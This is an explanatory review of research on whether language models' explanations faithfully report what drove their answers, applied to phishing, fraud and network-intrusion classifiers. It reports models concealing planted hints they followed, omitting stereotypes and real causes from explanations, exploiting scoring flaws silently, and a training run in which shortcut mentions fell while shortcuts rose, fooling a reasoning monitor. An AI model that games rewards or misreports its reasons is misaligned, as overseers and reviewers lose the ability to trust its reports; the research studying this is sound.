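Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established this kind of experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one task, models had to choose between two people with too little information to decide, plus a small added detail that made either choice slightly more plausible. As Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) explain in *Walk the Talk?*, a model that chose according to a stereotype could use the detail to justify its choice. Turpin and colleagues found explanations that cited the detail in this way and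 didn't mention the stereotype.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the written reasoning instead of the question by cutting it short, adding errors or paraphrasing it. Young (2026) reports in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that models could still reach correct answers after such changes, which suggests that the reasoning was sometimes written to justify an answer already chosen. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, using 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, law and code. They inserted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning. To pass, the model had to change its position in the reasoning or the answer, and the two had to agree unless the model explained the departure. Models failed in 49.7 percent of cases, mostly because the reasoning and answer disagreed. A model could also fail by rightly keeping its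 original position, so the figure may include cases where the reasoning was not misleading. Accuracy was a poor predictor of the result after Han and colleagues controlled for differences between models and tasks.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the planted-cue method to reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. Later accounts differ on how often the models disclosed a hint they had used. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts it at well under 20 percent of cases, while Young reports rates as low as 25 percent for some kinds of hint. Training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure at first, then stopped helping. Models also exploited flaws in their scoring without mentioning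 it, although nobody had trained them against a monitor that read their reasoning.

Young's own experiment extends this work to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It used 498 questions from two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, and six misleading hints, including a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer, and leaked information. Young kept the 10,506 responses in which the model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to, then searched both the model's reasoning and the answer shown to the user for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked".

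| Keyword in the reasoning? | Keyword in the visible answer? | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the visible answers would have found no trace of the hint in about 67 percent of cases, compared with about 12 percent for someone who also read the reasoning. These rates differed widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 visible answers, whereas *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion paper, reports that Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in 79.9 percent of answers and 99.3 percent of reasoning texts. The rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models that followed the professor said so in both the answer and the reasoning 58.8 percent of the time, but when they followed a supposed earlier answer, the keyword appeared only in the reasoning in 72.2 percent of cases.

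Young's keywords turned up in 88 percent of the reasoning texts, far above the disclosure rates from the Anthropic study. Different models may account for part of this, but a text can also mention a professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Words on Young's list such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons, especially in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. The model might also have given some of the wrong answers without a hint. In another paper, Young found that changing only the method of judging disclosure can move the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. The gap between reasoning and visible answers is therefore better established than any single percentage.

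How hard a hint is to use also seems to matter. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini models answered GPQA questions with a simple hint, a complex hint or no hint. The simple hint put a wrong answer in metadata around the question. The complex hint gave a rule for calculating the wrong answer, which the models could not reliably apply without writing out the steps. The models followed the simple hint well above the no-hint baseline rate and frequently concealed it. They followed the complex hint hardly more than the baseline, and often wrote about it when they did. The 2026 paper repeated the comparison on eleven models, and its results support the conclusion in its title. This is discouraging for the payroll email, because a confidentiality footer requires no calculation, so a model could react to it without writing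 anything out.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into models' own reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the models' answers, but their explanations seldom mentioned them. For the most extreme insertions, Qwen3-235B disclosed the planted thought in 17.9 percent of cases.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial cues like these. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used counterfactual experiments to look for the causes of ordinary behaviour, and found cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of the decision. It also cites earlier work in which a model could answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Neither finding shows how common unfaithful reasoning is in normal use.

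### Changing one concept at a time

Matton and colleagues worked with facts that were already in the question, which is closer to what a reviewer needs to know about an email. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as follows:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as two job candidates' ages, genders and skills.
2. The helper rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced and everything else unchanged.
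3. The model being tested answers each version 50 times and explains every answer.
4. The researchers calculate how far each edit moves the distribution of answers. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The average over a concept's edits is its effect.
5. The helper reads the explanations and records how often they imply that the concept influenced the answer.
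6. Faithfulness is the correlation, across concepts, between the effects and these mention rates.

A question usually contains too few concepts for a reliable correlation, so the researchers fitted one statistical model to all the questions together. They assumed that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size.

In one question from the stereotype task, a rich man and a low-income man have volunteered for a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to choose who is generally incompetent, with "undetermined" as an option.

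| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | Mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | Mentioned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |

GPT-4o's explanations always discussed what the men were doing, which barely affected its answers, and never discussed their wealth, which affected them most. All three models almost always chose "undetermined", and the GPT models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. But once the helper had removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models frequently picked the man who asked for help. The actions were just as ambiguous as before, so the mention of wealth must have been part of the reason the models chose "undetermined". Matton and colleagues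 attribute this to safety training that discourages potentially harmful answers.

The second omission, social bias, was the more familiar one. When the helper swapped the two men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was now the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick him. Its explanations never gave income as a reason.

The explanations also left out ordinary medical evidence, not only subjects that a model's developers might well have trained it to avoid. In one licensing-exam question, a young woman has collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food and further fluids. Of all the concepts, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, at 0.32, yet no explanation mentioned it. At least 96 percent of the explanations cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less.

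Across 30 questions per task, the faithfulness scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude were 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62 on the stereotype questions, and 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30 on the medical ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so these scores don't establish that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave the most faithful explanations. On the stereotype questions, for example, the ranges run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's omissions also more often concerned social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concerned the effect of safety training, so GPT-3.5's omissions may be more harmful despite its higher score.

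Like the deletion tests, the method can underrate a concept when another one carries the same information. Mayne and colleagues also object that when they applied the method to breast cancer data, changing one concept at a time produced medically inconsistent patient records.

### Explanations that help prediction and still omit the cause

Mayne and colleagues' own study had a more favourable result. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of related cases from seven datasets. The datasets covered three medical conditions, employees leaving their jobs, income, a bank's marketing campaign and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Every model's explanations helped other models predict its answers, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11.0 to 36.5 percent of the largest possible improvement.

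The benefit depended heavily on the subject, with an average normalised gain of 42.8 percent for diabetes and only 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas. Some models had no measurable gain on some datasets. The researchers also counted explanations as highly misleading when all five predictor models gave the wrong prediction after seeing them. The share of these was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2, 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

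In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, although by that principle it should have let the car continue again.

In the income data, however, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggled to describe how they used relevant facts, and were not mainly hiding social bias. This conclusion fits Matton and colleagues' medical results better than their stereotype results.

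The favourable and unfavourable findings can both be true of the same explanations. A phishing classifier might decide 90 out of 100 emails by the sender's domain and the other ten by the footer, while its explanations always cite the domain. Without the explanations, an observer might predict the label correctly for 65 of the 90 emails and five of the ten, or 70 in all. With them, the observer might get 85 of the 90 but none of the ten. Accuracy would rise from 70 to 85 percent, which is half of the possible improvement and more than any model achieved in Mayne and colleagues' study. In a planted-hint experiment, researchers would examine only the ten emails decided by the footer and find that none of the explanations disclosed it.

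The two designs also involve different kinds of causes. Any medical explanation would discuss blood pressure and chest pain, but not a planted answer in the metadata. In the swap control described earlier, an outside model's explanations preserved most of the gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from describing how a sensible decision-maker would decide. That description fails when a classifier has learned to rely on something odd, such as a footer.

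Mayne and colleagues reasonably object that planted hints mislead newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. But the average they prefer has a weakness in fraud and phishing, where the sender chooses the input, because a criminal who discovers the footer's effect will not send a representative sample of emails. Mayne and colleagues themselves caution that an average may not be enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

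### Asking a model to reverse its own label

Another way to question a classifier is to ask what change to the input would have changed its label. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) had ten models label a text, edit it as little as possible to flip their own label, and then label the edited version. An edit counted as faithful if the label flipped. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and ranged from one billion to over 70 billion parameters. Unlike most of the other studies, this one involved classifying text. The models judged whether a film review was positive or negative and whether one sentence followed from another.

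The share of edits that successfully flipped the label rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also more often changed the words that people had marked as evidence.

The choice of prompt, though, could make the edits look better but less faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues told a model to first name the key reasons for its label and then edit those parts of the text, the edits became smaller and closer to the human markings, but they flipped the label less often. Giving the model the conversation in which it had chosen the label produced the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task.

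If asked to identify and edit its key evidence in the payroll email, a language-model classifier would probably name the lookalike domain and correct it. If the label then stayed at phishing, the reviewer would know that the domain did not decide it. A support tool could run this check automatically, with one request for an edit and one more run of the classifier. An edit that flips the label is weaker evidence, because it shows one way to change the decision but may not show what caused it. For example, replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would reverse almost any classifier's label for a film review, whatever had produced the original label.

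### Language models as judges

Companies and researchers also use language models to grade other texts. Like a triage system, such a judge reads something, reaches a verdict and writes a justification. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges pairs of summaries of the same document, one written by a language model and one assembled from the document's own sentences by an older method. They kept the summaries the same but changed the information attached to them, showing the judge no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, a credible-looking badge that meant nothing, or swapped labels followed by a correction. The collection contained 1,000 summaries.

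Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels and badges. Tapwal and colleagues also measured the explanations separately for pairs on which the verdict stayed the same after the labels were swapped. This separates shifts in the verdicts from shifts in the explanations, both of which accuracy would miss. If the reasons change to suit a false label while the texts and the verdict stay the same, at least one of the two sets of reasons does not describe what decided the verdict.

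To fix this, Tapwal and colleagues made the judge collect its evidence before stating a preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the source document. The system then locks the notes, and the judge must score and rank the summaries from them alone. This made verdicts and explanations markedly more stable. Stability is only a proxy for faithfulness, as Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge, because a judge could ignore every badge and still misreport its reasons. A phishing system that locked its evidence first would be less likely to invent reasons to fit another filter's verdict. But if the footer influenced which passages the system noted, or how it scored them, the notes might not show it.

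### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can make explanations less informative without making the behaviour better. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

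Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduced in the forum thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes the run as small and not part of any production model. It explains that the 61 percent refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared, and that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the same period. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end, 46 of them unmentioned, for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though signs of shortcuts in the solutions were increasing.

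Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from a single comparison.

A company could unintentionally repeat this mistake with a phishing filter. Analysts would probably rate explanations that cite a lookalike domain above those that cite a footer. If the company trained the model on these ratings, the explanations might stop mentioning the footer while the labels still depended on it. Nobody has reported this in a phishing product, but the company's satisfaction figures would not reveal it. Detecting it would require removing footers from test emails and comparing the labels before and after the training.

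### From exam questions to flagged emails

The experiments show that a language model's explanation can omit something that influenced the model's answer and emphasize something that had little effect. So if an explanation doesn't mention the footer, a reviewer can't conclude that the classifier ignored it. It is unclear how often this happens with flagged emails, because the published rates vary with the model, the cue and the scoring method, and most come from questions with a fixed set of answers.

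Exam questions differ from security work in ways that could raise or lower the rate. A model may know the answer to an exam question from its training, so a hint has to outweigh that knowledge to change the answer. An email's label has to come largely from the email itself, where several signs of phishing often appear together, so changing one may not change the label. Exam questions also often require long reasoning, some of which the model needs to write down. A phishing verdict may need very little reasoning, and the comparison of simple and complex hints suggests that this makes it easier for a cue to affect the verdict without being mentioned in the explanation.

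The patient and bank customer records that Mayne and colleagues used are closer to payment data, but all of these experiments tested models that explain their own decisions. None tested whether a separate language model, when describing a fraud classifier's attributions, reports an odd attribution or replaces it with a more sensible one.

Several of the planted cues have close equivalents in an analyst's queue. A supposed earlier answer resembles a previous verdict on the same sender, a professor's opinion resembles a colleague's note, and an answer in the metadata resembles a tag from another filter. A security team could take a few hundred emails that it has already investigated and have the classifier label each one several times with and without a tag marking it as harmless. The repeated runs would show how much the labels vary by chance. The team could then count how many explanations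 mentioned the tag among the emails whose label the tag changed. It should count only mentions in the text on the reviewer's card, because most mentions of the hint in Young's experiment were in reasoning that never reached the visible answer.

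## Comparisons with computed feature importance in phishing, finance and intrusion detection

Planting a cue tests one possible cause at a time, and the tester has to think of that cause first. Researchers can instead compute how much each part of an input contributed to the label, usually with SHAP values, and compare the results with the explanation. They have done this with emails, loan records and network traffic, which are closer to a reviewer's work than exam questions are.

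### A supposed trade-off in phishing detection

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal gave three language models 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones, then calculated CC-SHAP, which compares the words that drove a model's label with the words that drove its explanation.

| Model | Phishing emails labelled correctly | Legitimate emails labelled correctly | CC-SHAP on phishing emails | CC-SHAP on legitimate emails |
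|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wizard 7B | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Kuikel and colleagues describe the contrast between the Llama models and Wizard as a trade-off between accuracy and self-consistency. Their experiment is too small to establish a general rule that would lead a security team to expect less faithful explanations from a more accurate filter. The Llama results also have a simpler explanation.

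The Llama models labelled every legitimate email correctly, but they also called most of the phishing emails legitimate, giving that label to 32 and 34 of the 40 emails overall. The researchers mention a possible bias towards "legitimate". A model that gives nearly every email the same label may draw on the same words in an email whether it is generating a label or an explanation, even if those words are not signs of phishing. One way to check is to have the model summarise each email and calculate CC-SHAP for the label and the summary. If that score were also around 0.97, the original score would provide little information about the explanations.

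The results within each model also show no sign of a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. All three models were more accurate on the legitimate emails and had slightly higher CC-SHAP scores on them. These differences are too small to show that accuracy and consistency rise together, but a trade-off would have produced lower CC-SHAP scores where accuracy was higher.

The contrast between the models is also little more than one comparison, because the two Llama models are closely related. Both were base versions, trained only to continue text, whereas Wizard's developers had trained it to follow instructions. This difference could affect how well a model labels emails on request and how it writes explanations. The accuracy figures are also rough, because there were only 20 phishing emails. Eight correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 19 to 64 percent.

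The models in the table had no special training in phishing detection. Kuikel and colleagues separately trained versions of all three on a collection of 5,000 emails. Accuracy on the validation emails was 90.9 percent for Llama 2, 93.3 percent for Llama 3 and 83.7 percent for Wizard, so Wizard went from most accurate to least accurate. CC-SHAP scores for these trained versions would have tested the trade-off much better, since it would have disappeared if the Llama models had kept their high scores.

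Even the improved accuracy may not carry over to a real inbox, because the phishing emails dated from 2015 to 2024 while the legitimate ones came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A classifier could do well just by recognising old business correspondence. Larger commercial models miss much less phishing than the untrained Llama models did. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), which used 19,131 phishing websites, the best model detected 93.86 percent of the phishing.

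### Stated and computed directions in financial data

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked whether language models know which way a feature moves their own predictions. They used four small open models and three tasks: predicting which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which borrowers would repay a loan, and which finance workers in Hong Kong would let their licences lapse. For each model and task, the procedure was as follows:

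1. The model sees all the features of one case and gives a probability, without an explanation.
2. The researchers compute SHAP values for 250 cases.
3. For each numerical feature, they calculate the correlation between its values and its SHAP values. A correlation above 0.1 counts as a positive direction, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral.
4. In a separate prompt, the model sees only the name of a feature and a description of the task, and answers "positive", "neutral" or "negative".
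5. The researchers count how often the answer matches the computed direction.

They ran the fourth step twice, once asking for only the answer and once also asking for a brief reason. The table gives the number of matches without a reason, then with one.

| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loans (12 features) | Licences (15 features) | All 47 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10, then 13 | 8, then 8 | 5, then 6 | 23, then 27 |
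| Llama 3.2 3B | 7, then 6 | 5, then 7 | 9, then 8 | 21, then 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3, then 6 | 4, then 3 | 4, then 5 | 11, then 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 7, then 4 | 3, then 7 | 4, then 5 | 14, then 16 |

Averaged over the three tasks, agreement ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Random guessing among three answers would give 33 percent. AlMarri and colleagues report that asking for a reason consistently improved agreement, but the improvement was modest, and Llama's total did not change.

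The 33 percent benchmark may also be too low. A model that never answered "neutral" and guessed at random between the other two answers would match about half of the features that had a positive or negative direction. If few features fall in the narrow neutral band, even Gemma's 57 percent is not much better than random guessing. AlMarri and colleagues recommend that future work also report a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

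Reducing SHAP values to a direction also discards information. Suppose a fraud classifier gives higher scores to both small payments, which thieves use to test stolen cards, and large ones. For payments of €100, €500 and €900, the SHAP values might be 20, −10 and 20 points. The correlation between amount and SHAP value is then zero, so the amount counts as neutral although it strongly affects every score. A feature with SHAP values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 could correlate perfectly with them and count as positive, although it barely affects the score.

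The larger limitation is that the models answered a general question about a feature, in a prompt that contained no company, borrower or employee, so they never explained a case. This tests a model's knowledge of itself, or perhaps only its knowledge of finance, more than the explanation a reviewer would read beside a flag. A feature's usual direction may not hold in a particular case. For example, a large payment might normally raise a fraud score but lower it for a customer who pays the same large rent every month. A model could be wrong about the general pattern and still explain that customer's score correctly, or the reverse.

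The wording of the question may have caused some of the mismatches. The question was what impact a feature would have on the classification task, and in the bankruptcy task the positive class was bankruptcy. Higher profits should therefore have a negative impact, but a model could easily output "positive" because profits are good for a company. In the two bankruptcy examples that AlMarri and colleagues describe in detail, the model's answer was "positive" while the SHAP values fell steeply as the feature rose. The researchers suspect that words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names influence the answers, and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes. If this changed the answers but not the predictions, the original answers must have come from the names.

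The models were also poor classifiers, scoring between 0.43 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Two of them ranked the licence cases worse than chance. The SHAP values of such models may contain a lot of noise, which no explanation could be expected to match. However, many mismatches occurred even among each model's three most important features, where noise should matter least. Gemma had the best average ranking score and the highest agreement, so these results don't suggest a trade-off between accuracy and faithful explanation.

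*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), a companion study of loan data by AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, came closer to testing explanations of individual cases. Three models each gave a repayment probability and a short explanation in the same answer. But the published comparison with SHAP values again uses separate questions about features in general, and it covers only two features. In all three models' answers, a higher debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely, but Gemma's SHAP values showed the opposite at high ratios. The other answers broadly matched the SHAP values, so the comparison only weakly supports the paper's statement that self-explanations often fail to align with them.

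In the same study, LightGBM, a conventional classifier trained on the loan data, treated a higher interest rate as a sign that the borrower would repay, while all three language models treated it as a sign of default. "The high interest rate indicates risk" would therefore be a reasonable explanation of the language models' predictions but a false one of LightGBM's, even for the same borrower.

### Explaining another system's decision

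This matters wherever a conventional classifier chooses the label and a language model writes the explanation. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that had to work out the classifier's reasons for itself. They trained two classifiers on 39,239 loans with 24 features each. Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. The language model then saw a borrower's features, the predicted probability of default and the actual outcome, and chose four features as the most important to the prediction. The table shows how many of its choices were among the classifier's top four, over about 500 borrowers.

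| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four features at random would give 16.7 percent. Without examples, the best result was only a few points higher, and three of the six results were well below chance. A result below chance means the models consistently picked features other than those the classifier relied on most. Geng and colleagues think the models relied instead on general ideas about credit risk.

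Part of the gap may come from how the researchers ranked the features for logistic regression. They multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value, so unless the values are centred on their averages, a feature can rank high for nearly every borrower, even those whose value is close to average. A sensible credit analyst wouldn't mention the feature for those borrowers. This would also explain why two worked examples helped so much more with logistic regression than with XGBoost, whose top features vary more from one borrower to the next.

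The models did far better when they were given the ranking. Asked to copy it, they made one error in 3,000 outputs, writing "Months" instead of "Years" in a feature's name. Some systems therefore restrict the language model to computed scores. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a detector of accounts that move criminals' money, in which the language model may cite only the ten features with the largest SHAP values. In *ExAI5G* (2026), language models scored up to 0.99 for faithfulness to the supplied attributions on 20 network cases. But An, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded but Misleading* that an explanation can cite the words that triggered a scam detector and still misrepresent their meaning by describing them as routine.

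### How far to trust the computed scores

When an explanation disagrees with SHAP values, the SHAP values could be wrong. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on four collections of network traffic. They measured rank agreement, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and negative when they tend to be opposite. Average agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.31 across the four collections. These averages mix classifiers that may use different features, so a comparison on a single classifier is more informative. For one neural network, the agreement between LIME and SHAP was −0.14.

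Checking an explanation of that network's decisions against LIME could therefore lead to the opposite verdict from checking it against SHAP. One possible cause is that both methods alter inputs in ways that break the rules of network traffic. They may, for example, give a message a setting that exists only in a different protocol. Deletion tests have the same problem with unnatural inputs.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built versions of the methods that take these rules into account and tested how well each method's scores predicted the effect of replacing the top features with average values. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in five of 12 comparisons. SHAP was much steadier, with an average correlation for the neural network of 0.63 in the standard version and 0.62 in the new one. This is some reason to prefer SHAP as a reference, at least for this kind of data.

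Values in financial records also constrain one another. The licence data that AlMarri and colleagues used includes each employee's longest, average and shortest time in a job. SHAP replaces these values separately, so it can create an employee whose shortest job lasted longer than their longest. The amount of computation required adds to the uncertainty. Calculating SHAP values for one loan took about 440 runs of the language model, even with only four orderings of the features, and the whole study needed about 1.32 million runs. The researchers acknowledge that different settings could have produced different SHAP values. An independent check would be to change a few of the disputed features in realistic ways and see which way the prediction moves.

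### Removing the tokens that an explanation cites

The deletion tests by Kong and colleagues require no attribution method. GPT-4o labelled messages in Modbus, a protocol for controlling industrial equipment, as normal or critical, with about 98 percent accuracy on two public datasets. Each message consisted of a few tokens for its direction, command, device, length, timing and error code. GPT-4o copied out its evidence in a second step, after its label was fixed.

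Every cited token was present in the message, so grounding was perfect. Keeping only the cited tokens preserved the label in 95.64 percent of cases. Removing them changed the label in 73.15 percent of cases overall, but the rate was 95.27 percent for critical labels and only 44.19 percent for normal ones.

The overall rate depends on the mix of cases. The published figures imply that about 57 percent of the tested messages were labeled critical. If only 1 percent were, as might happen in a quiet control room, the same rates for each label would give an overall rate of about 45 percent.

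The prompt helps to explain the difference. It instructs GPT-4o to treat reading data from a device as generally normal, and it lists danger signs such as unexpected commands, error codes and bursts of messages. Suppose a message is routine except for an error code, and GPT-4o labels it critical and cites the code. Removing the code leaves nothing suspicious, so the label changes. Now suppose every token is routine, and the explanation for the normal label cites the timing and the absence of an error. Removing the cited tokens leaves only routine ones, so the label stays normal. The explanation fails the removal test even if it accurately describes what GPT-4o based the label on.

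Some normal labels did change, perhaps because a command that only reads data is real evidence that a message is harmless, so losing it could justify a different label. But the prompt's instructions also class malformed commands as critical, and a message with no command may look malformed. Removing the same number of uncited tokens would help show how many changes came from the gaps left by removal. Kong and colleagues also had GPT-4o propose a change to one cited token that would reverse the label, which worked in only 23.43 percent of cases. This rate may be lower partly because such an edit leaves no gap, although removal also often took out several tokens at once.

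These messages are an easier test than emails because each has only a few fields and the prompt describes most of the signs that matter. There are therefore few odd cues, such as a footer, that an explanation could leave out.

### Why a harmless label is hard to support

The same difficulty arises with any label that means "nothing is wrong", because the classifier often assigns it after finding nothing suspicious anywhere, which leaves no passage to quote. One lookalike domain can be enough to show that an email is phishing, but a criminal can copy every harmless sentence from a genuine email, so no single sentence can show that an email is safe.

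The phishing experiment by Kuikel and colleagues included an email posing as a customer survey from Chase Bank. Llama 2 labelled it legitimate, citing the subject line about a survey, the sender's name, Chase Bank, and the survey link. The sender supplied all three details, and a good forgery would include them too. Wizard labelled the email phishing and cited the sender's address, which did not belong to the bank's domain. Yet Llama 2's CC-SHAP score for this email was 0.991, against 0.285 for Wizard, so a reviewer who relied on the score would have preferred the explanation that supported the wrong label.

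"Harmless" labels should be tested better because people are less likely to check them, for example when Microsoft's triage agent closes a false alarm itself. A useful explanation would list what the system checked and what it found, such as that the sender's address is on the company's official list and that the links lead to the same domain. The address is positive evidence that a reviewer can verify.

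When an explanation cites the absence of evidence, adding that evidence is a better test than removing other evidence. For example, if an explanation attributes a filter's "legitimate" label to an email having no suspicious links, a tester can insert one and run the filter again. If the label stays the same, their absence cannot have been essential to it. If the label changes, the filter at least responds to suspicious links.

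### Training a model to select the evidence

Another solution is to build a classifier that has to choose its evidence first. Nguyen, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this phishing localisation in *An Innovative Information Theory-based Approach to Tackle and Enhance The Transparency*. Their system has two neural networks. The selector reads the whole email and scores each sentence, then the classifier labels the email using only the selected sentences. The reviewer sees the highest-scoring sentence instead of a written explanation.

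Nobody has to mark the right sentences for the training data, since the system learns from the labels of whole emails. The training maximises the following quantity:

Information that the selected sentences give about the label − λ × information that they give about the whole email

The first part rewards selecting sentences that let the classifier predict the label. The second part penalises long selections, because otherwise the selector could pass on the entire email. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

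Nguyen and colleagues used about 40,000 emails, half of them phishing. With only the top sentence from each email, the classifier labelled 99.33 percent correctly. This design guarantees that the cited sentence supports the label, because the classifier uses nothing else. But the sentence may still be a poor reason for the label, because the selector could signal the label through its choice of sentence. For example, it could select a greeting whenever an email looks like phishing and a signature whenever it looks legitimate. The classifier would learn that greetings mean phishing, and accuracy would be excellent even though the highlighted sentences were useless.

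To counter this danger, the researchers also trained the classifier on randomly selected sentences, so that it would learn from the content of the sentences. Together with the penalty on long selections, this raised accuracy from 98.92 to 99.33 percent. The improvement doesn't show whether any signalling remained. A stronger check would be to give the selected sentences to a separate classifier that had not been trained with the selector.

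The accuracy on legitimate emails is a reason to make that check. Half of the emails were legitimate, so the system must have labelled nearly all of them correctly from one sentence each, even though one harmless sentence is weak evidence that the rest of the email is harmless. Signalling could explain this, as could differences between the sources, since an Enron manager's sentence may be easy to recognise regardless of its content.

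A second measure, applied only to the phishing emails, counted how often the top sentence contained words associated with persuasion techniques such as urgency and authority. The researchers compiled the word lists with ChatGPT. The result was 98.95 percent, but five other selection methods scored between 95.0 and 98.1 percent. Phishing emails are full of such words, so judging these figures would require a score for randomly chosen sentences. In a survey, 25 university students and staff looked at the selected sentences from ten phishing emails. In 81 percent of responses, they agreed that the sentence would influence users to follow the email's instructions. Both results concern how persuasive the sentences are, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

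An odd cue can also affect the label without appearing in the highlighted sentence. In the payroll email, the selector might choose the sentence about the five o'clock deadline only because the email contains a confidentiality footer. The classifier would then base its label on the deadline. A tester could check for this by deleting the footer and seeing whether the selector still chooses the same sentence.

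## Grades given to the text of explanations

Most developers of phishing and security tools grade the explanation as a piece of text, by how well it reads, whether an expert approves of it, or whether it matches the facts of an attack. They don't delete the cited evidence or compute which words mattered. A tester can check these grades on the payroll email by replacing the footer explanation, which gave the real cause of the label, with the domain explanation, which did not. If a grade measures faithfulness, it should fall after the swap.

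### Fluency and reading ease

*MultiPhishGuard* (Xue, Spero and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which three GPT-4o agents separately examine an email's text, links and headers. Each agent gives a verdict, a confidence score and its reasons. The system weights the agents' predictions differently for each email and adds them into a phishing score. Another agent, the simplifier, rewrites the three sets of reasons as one explanation in everyday language. The system correctly labelled 97.89 percent of about 4,000 emails.

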